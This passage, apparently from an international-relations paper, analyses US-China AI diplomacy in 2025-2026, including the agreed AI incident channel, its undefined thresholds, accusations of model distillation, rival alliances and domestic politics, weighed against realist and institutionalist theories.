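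The United States then refused to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, though signing would have committed it to almost nothing. Britain also declined, but about sixty countries, including China, endorsed the statement. Realism does little to explain a refusal of this kind. The statement gave China nothing it could use, so concern about China's gains is an unlikely reason. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, and the new administration was undoing Biden's AI rules at home.

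### The summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and Xi visited Washington in September. According to Ng, the meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and an agreement to communicate better about the risks of AI. The Board of Trade dates from the May summit, and the AI arrangements took shape in September.

On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that export controls on chips were not discussed and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. The exchange took place within the regular trade consultations, and the Chinese side called it "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related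 issues* (2026). Keeping chips out made agreement easier, but it also ruled out easing the export controls, the obvious way to compensate Beijing if it thought it would gain less than Washington.

Beijing accepted within the week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue and a "communication channel for AI incidents" as its seventh item. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if an AI agent caused damage during a naval confrontation.

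The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Xinhua's list still calls it AI. More seriously, the White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), and it was unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

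These gaps matter because a channel can create new misunderstandings if the two sides haven't defined what it covers. Suppose Washington thought an "incident" meant a model escaping its developer's control, while Beijing thought it also covered a fake video of a Chinese leader. Washington might ignore an alert about a fake video made with an American model, and Beijing might take the silence as bad faith. Institutionalists value such channels for the information they supply, but this one can't supply much until the two sides agree on what to report.

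American officials also made clear that they wanted to limit cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Offensive realists would expect that reason from the leader of the country that is ahead. Kratsios's objection is different because it would apply even if China were far behind.

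Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthroughs but thought the working groups could keep disputes from escalating. That seems about right, because an incident channel gives neither side much of an advantage, and a government that wants the largest possible lead could still agree to one.

### The November round

The governments had set the next exchange for November. People close to the Chinese negotiators said that time had been short in September and that the two sides had left the details for then, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary on what the talks would cover. It listed three subjects:

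1. What counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and how to grade such cases.
2. Which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if one side fails to report.
3. How to give China a full part in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard.

The second subject is close to what Keohane and Martin would recommend, including consequences for a side that breaks the rules. Kratsios's objection to global governance applies directly to the third.

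Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October for the meeting's date and attendees, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. It was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott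 Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews.com, noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

Exchanging testing practices would challenge the relative-gains argument more than an incident channel would, because Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations as riskier to share than protocols. If American officials did explain how to test for dangerous abilities, they would be accepting some capability spillover to China in return for safety.

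It is doubtful that they have done so yet, because there is no clear public evidence that the November round took place. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), says Xi called for coordination so that AI "always remains under human control" and Trump for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. It mentions no session of the dialogue. On 24 November, an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri in Caixin still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met quietly, but neither government appears to have published any results by early December.

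If the round was delayed, concern about relative gains is a poor explanation, because defining an incident would give neither country an advantage. A crowded summit agenda or a disagreement over the role of other countries would explain the delay better. For institutionalists, a missed date two months after an agreement is disappointing but not yet serious, though it would become serious if talks lapsed again for as long as they did after Geneva.

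On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", AsiaOne reported. This would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account of the meeting contains only Xi's general remark about human control, whereas in 2024 both governments published the same commitment. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

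Such a rule would also benefit the two countries less equally than one for nuclear weapons. If one country has better autonomous drones, or expects an enemy to jam its radio links, it gives up more by keeping a human in every decision. A vague word such as "major" lets both governments sign without working out which of them would give up more, and leaves each free to interpret the word later.

### Accusations of model extraction

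While diplomats were discussing a channel, the American government was accusing Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, which means training on those models' answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, close to what a heavy user might send, so individual accounts would have been hard to spot.

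The formal accusation against six companies followed in September, the same month Washington proposed the alert system. China denied the accusation. Much of the public evidence deserves some caution because it comes from American companies that compete with cheaper Chinese models and would benefit from a crackdown. Still, the scale Anthropic described would be hard to explain as ordinary use.

Mearsheimer would expect a country that is behind to take what it can from the leader, and the leader to try to stop it. But a company could copy a competitor's product cheaply without caring about the balance of power. The accusations are also weak evidence of whether China would keep an agreement, since it had never promised to prevent distillation. They affect cooperation mainly because an official who believes that Chinese companies are already learning from public access to American models will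 be very reluctant to give Chinese experts closer access for safety tests.

### Rival institutions

Both governments have also been forming their own groups. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries gain access to AI. Three days earlier, the White House had published a plan to export American AI systems to its partners. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries, not including China, that promise to cooperate on the supply of minerals, chips and computing power. Its early members included Japan, South Korea, Israel and Britain, and India joined in February 2026.

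In a 2019 article, Mearsheimer predicted that the United States and China would each lead its own order, with a thin set of global institutions for matters such as arms control on which the two had to deal with each other. The record on AI looks broadly similar, with little dialogue between the rivals and more cooperation among partners. This is probably his most successful prediction in this field.

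Institutionalists can reply that they expect states to cooperate most with those whose interests they share. The two explanations differ on how exclusive the groups will become. If the rivalry dominates everything, other states should have to choose a side. So far many have avoided choosing. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, for example, belong to Pax Silica and still do a lot of business with China.

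Washington has also opposed institutions in which China would be only one member among many. It asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan reported, and in Shenzhen Trump again rejected global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A realist would say the leading country has the most to lose from common rules, and Beijing's support for the United Nations fits that reasoning. But the Trump administration has also resisted binding rules for AI companies at home, where China would have no say in them.

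### Lobbying, personal diplomacy and domestic politics

Commercial lobbying may explain the easing of chip controls at least as well as any estimate of Chinese power does. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued publicly against the controls and met Trump shortly before the H20 decision was reversed in July 2025. He also attended the Beijing and Washington summits in 2026. The timing of the meeting doesn't prove that lobbying caused the reversal.

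Lobbying can't explain the 2022 controls, which Washington imposed despite Nvidia's opposition. The administration also doesn't always have a single view for a lobbyist to change. Treasury Secretary Bessent had to play down differences with Commerce Secretary Lutnick over chip restrictions, according to AsiaOne. Both realist theories treat a state as one actor with one estimate of its rival's gain, so they don't account for disputes between departments.

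Leaders' personal diplomacy helps to explain why AI appeared on the agenda. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and planned a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and they needed results to announce at each one. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both sides might start with something "relatively easy". He was talking about farm trade, but a channel with no definitions is also relatively easy to agree on. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, the first time he had done so for a foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

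Trump's remark is less reassuring than he intended. Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely the relationship is to continue, and one that rests on two leaders will end when either leaves office. The Geneva dialogue held under Biden did not continue under Trump.

Domestic politics also affected what each leader wanted from the talks. The Republicans had just lost heavily in the midterm elections, and Trump asked Xi to buy more from American farmers. The two governments had extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027, so both had reason to avoid a quarrel before then. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, analysts named the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the improved relations.

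Trade negotiators run the AI talks, so the dialogue may be little more than a by-product of the trade truce. In that case, it should fade if the tariff war resumes, however dangerous AI has become by then. If officials kept exchanging warnings during a tariff war, that would be much better evidence for the institutionalist view than anything the two governments have signed so far.
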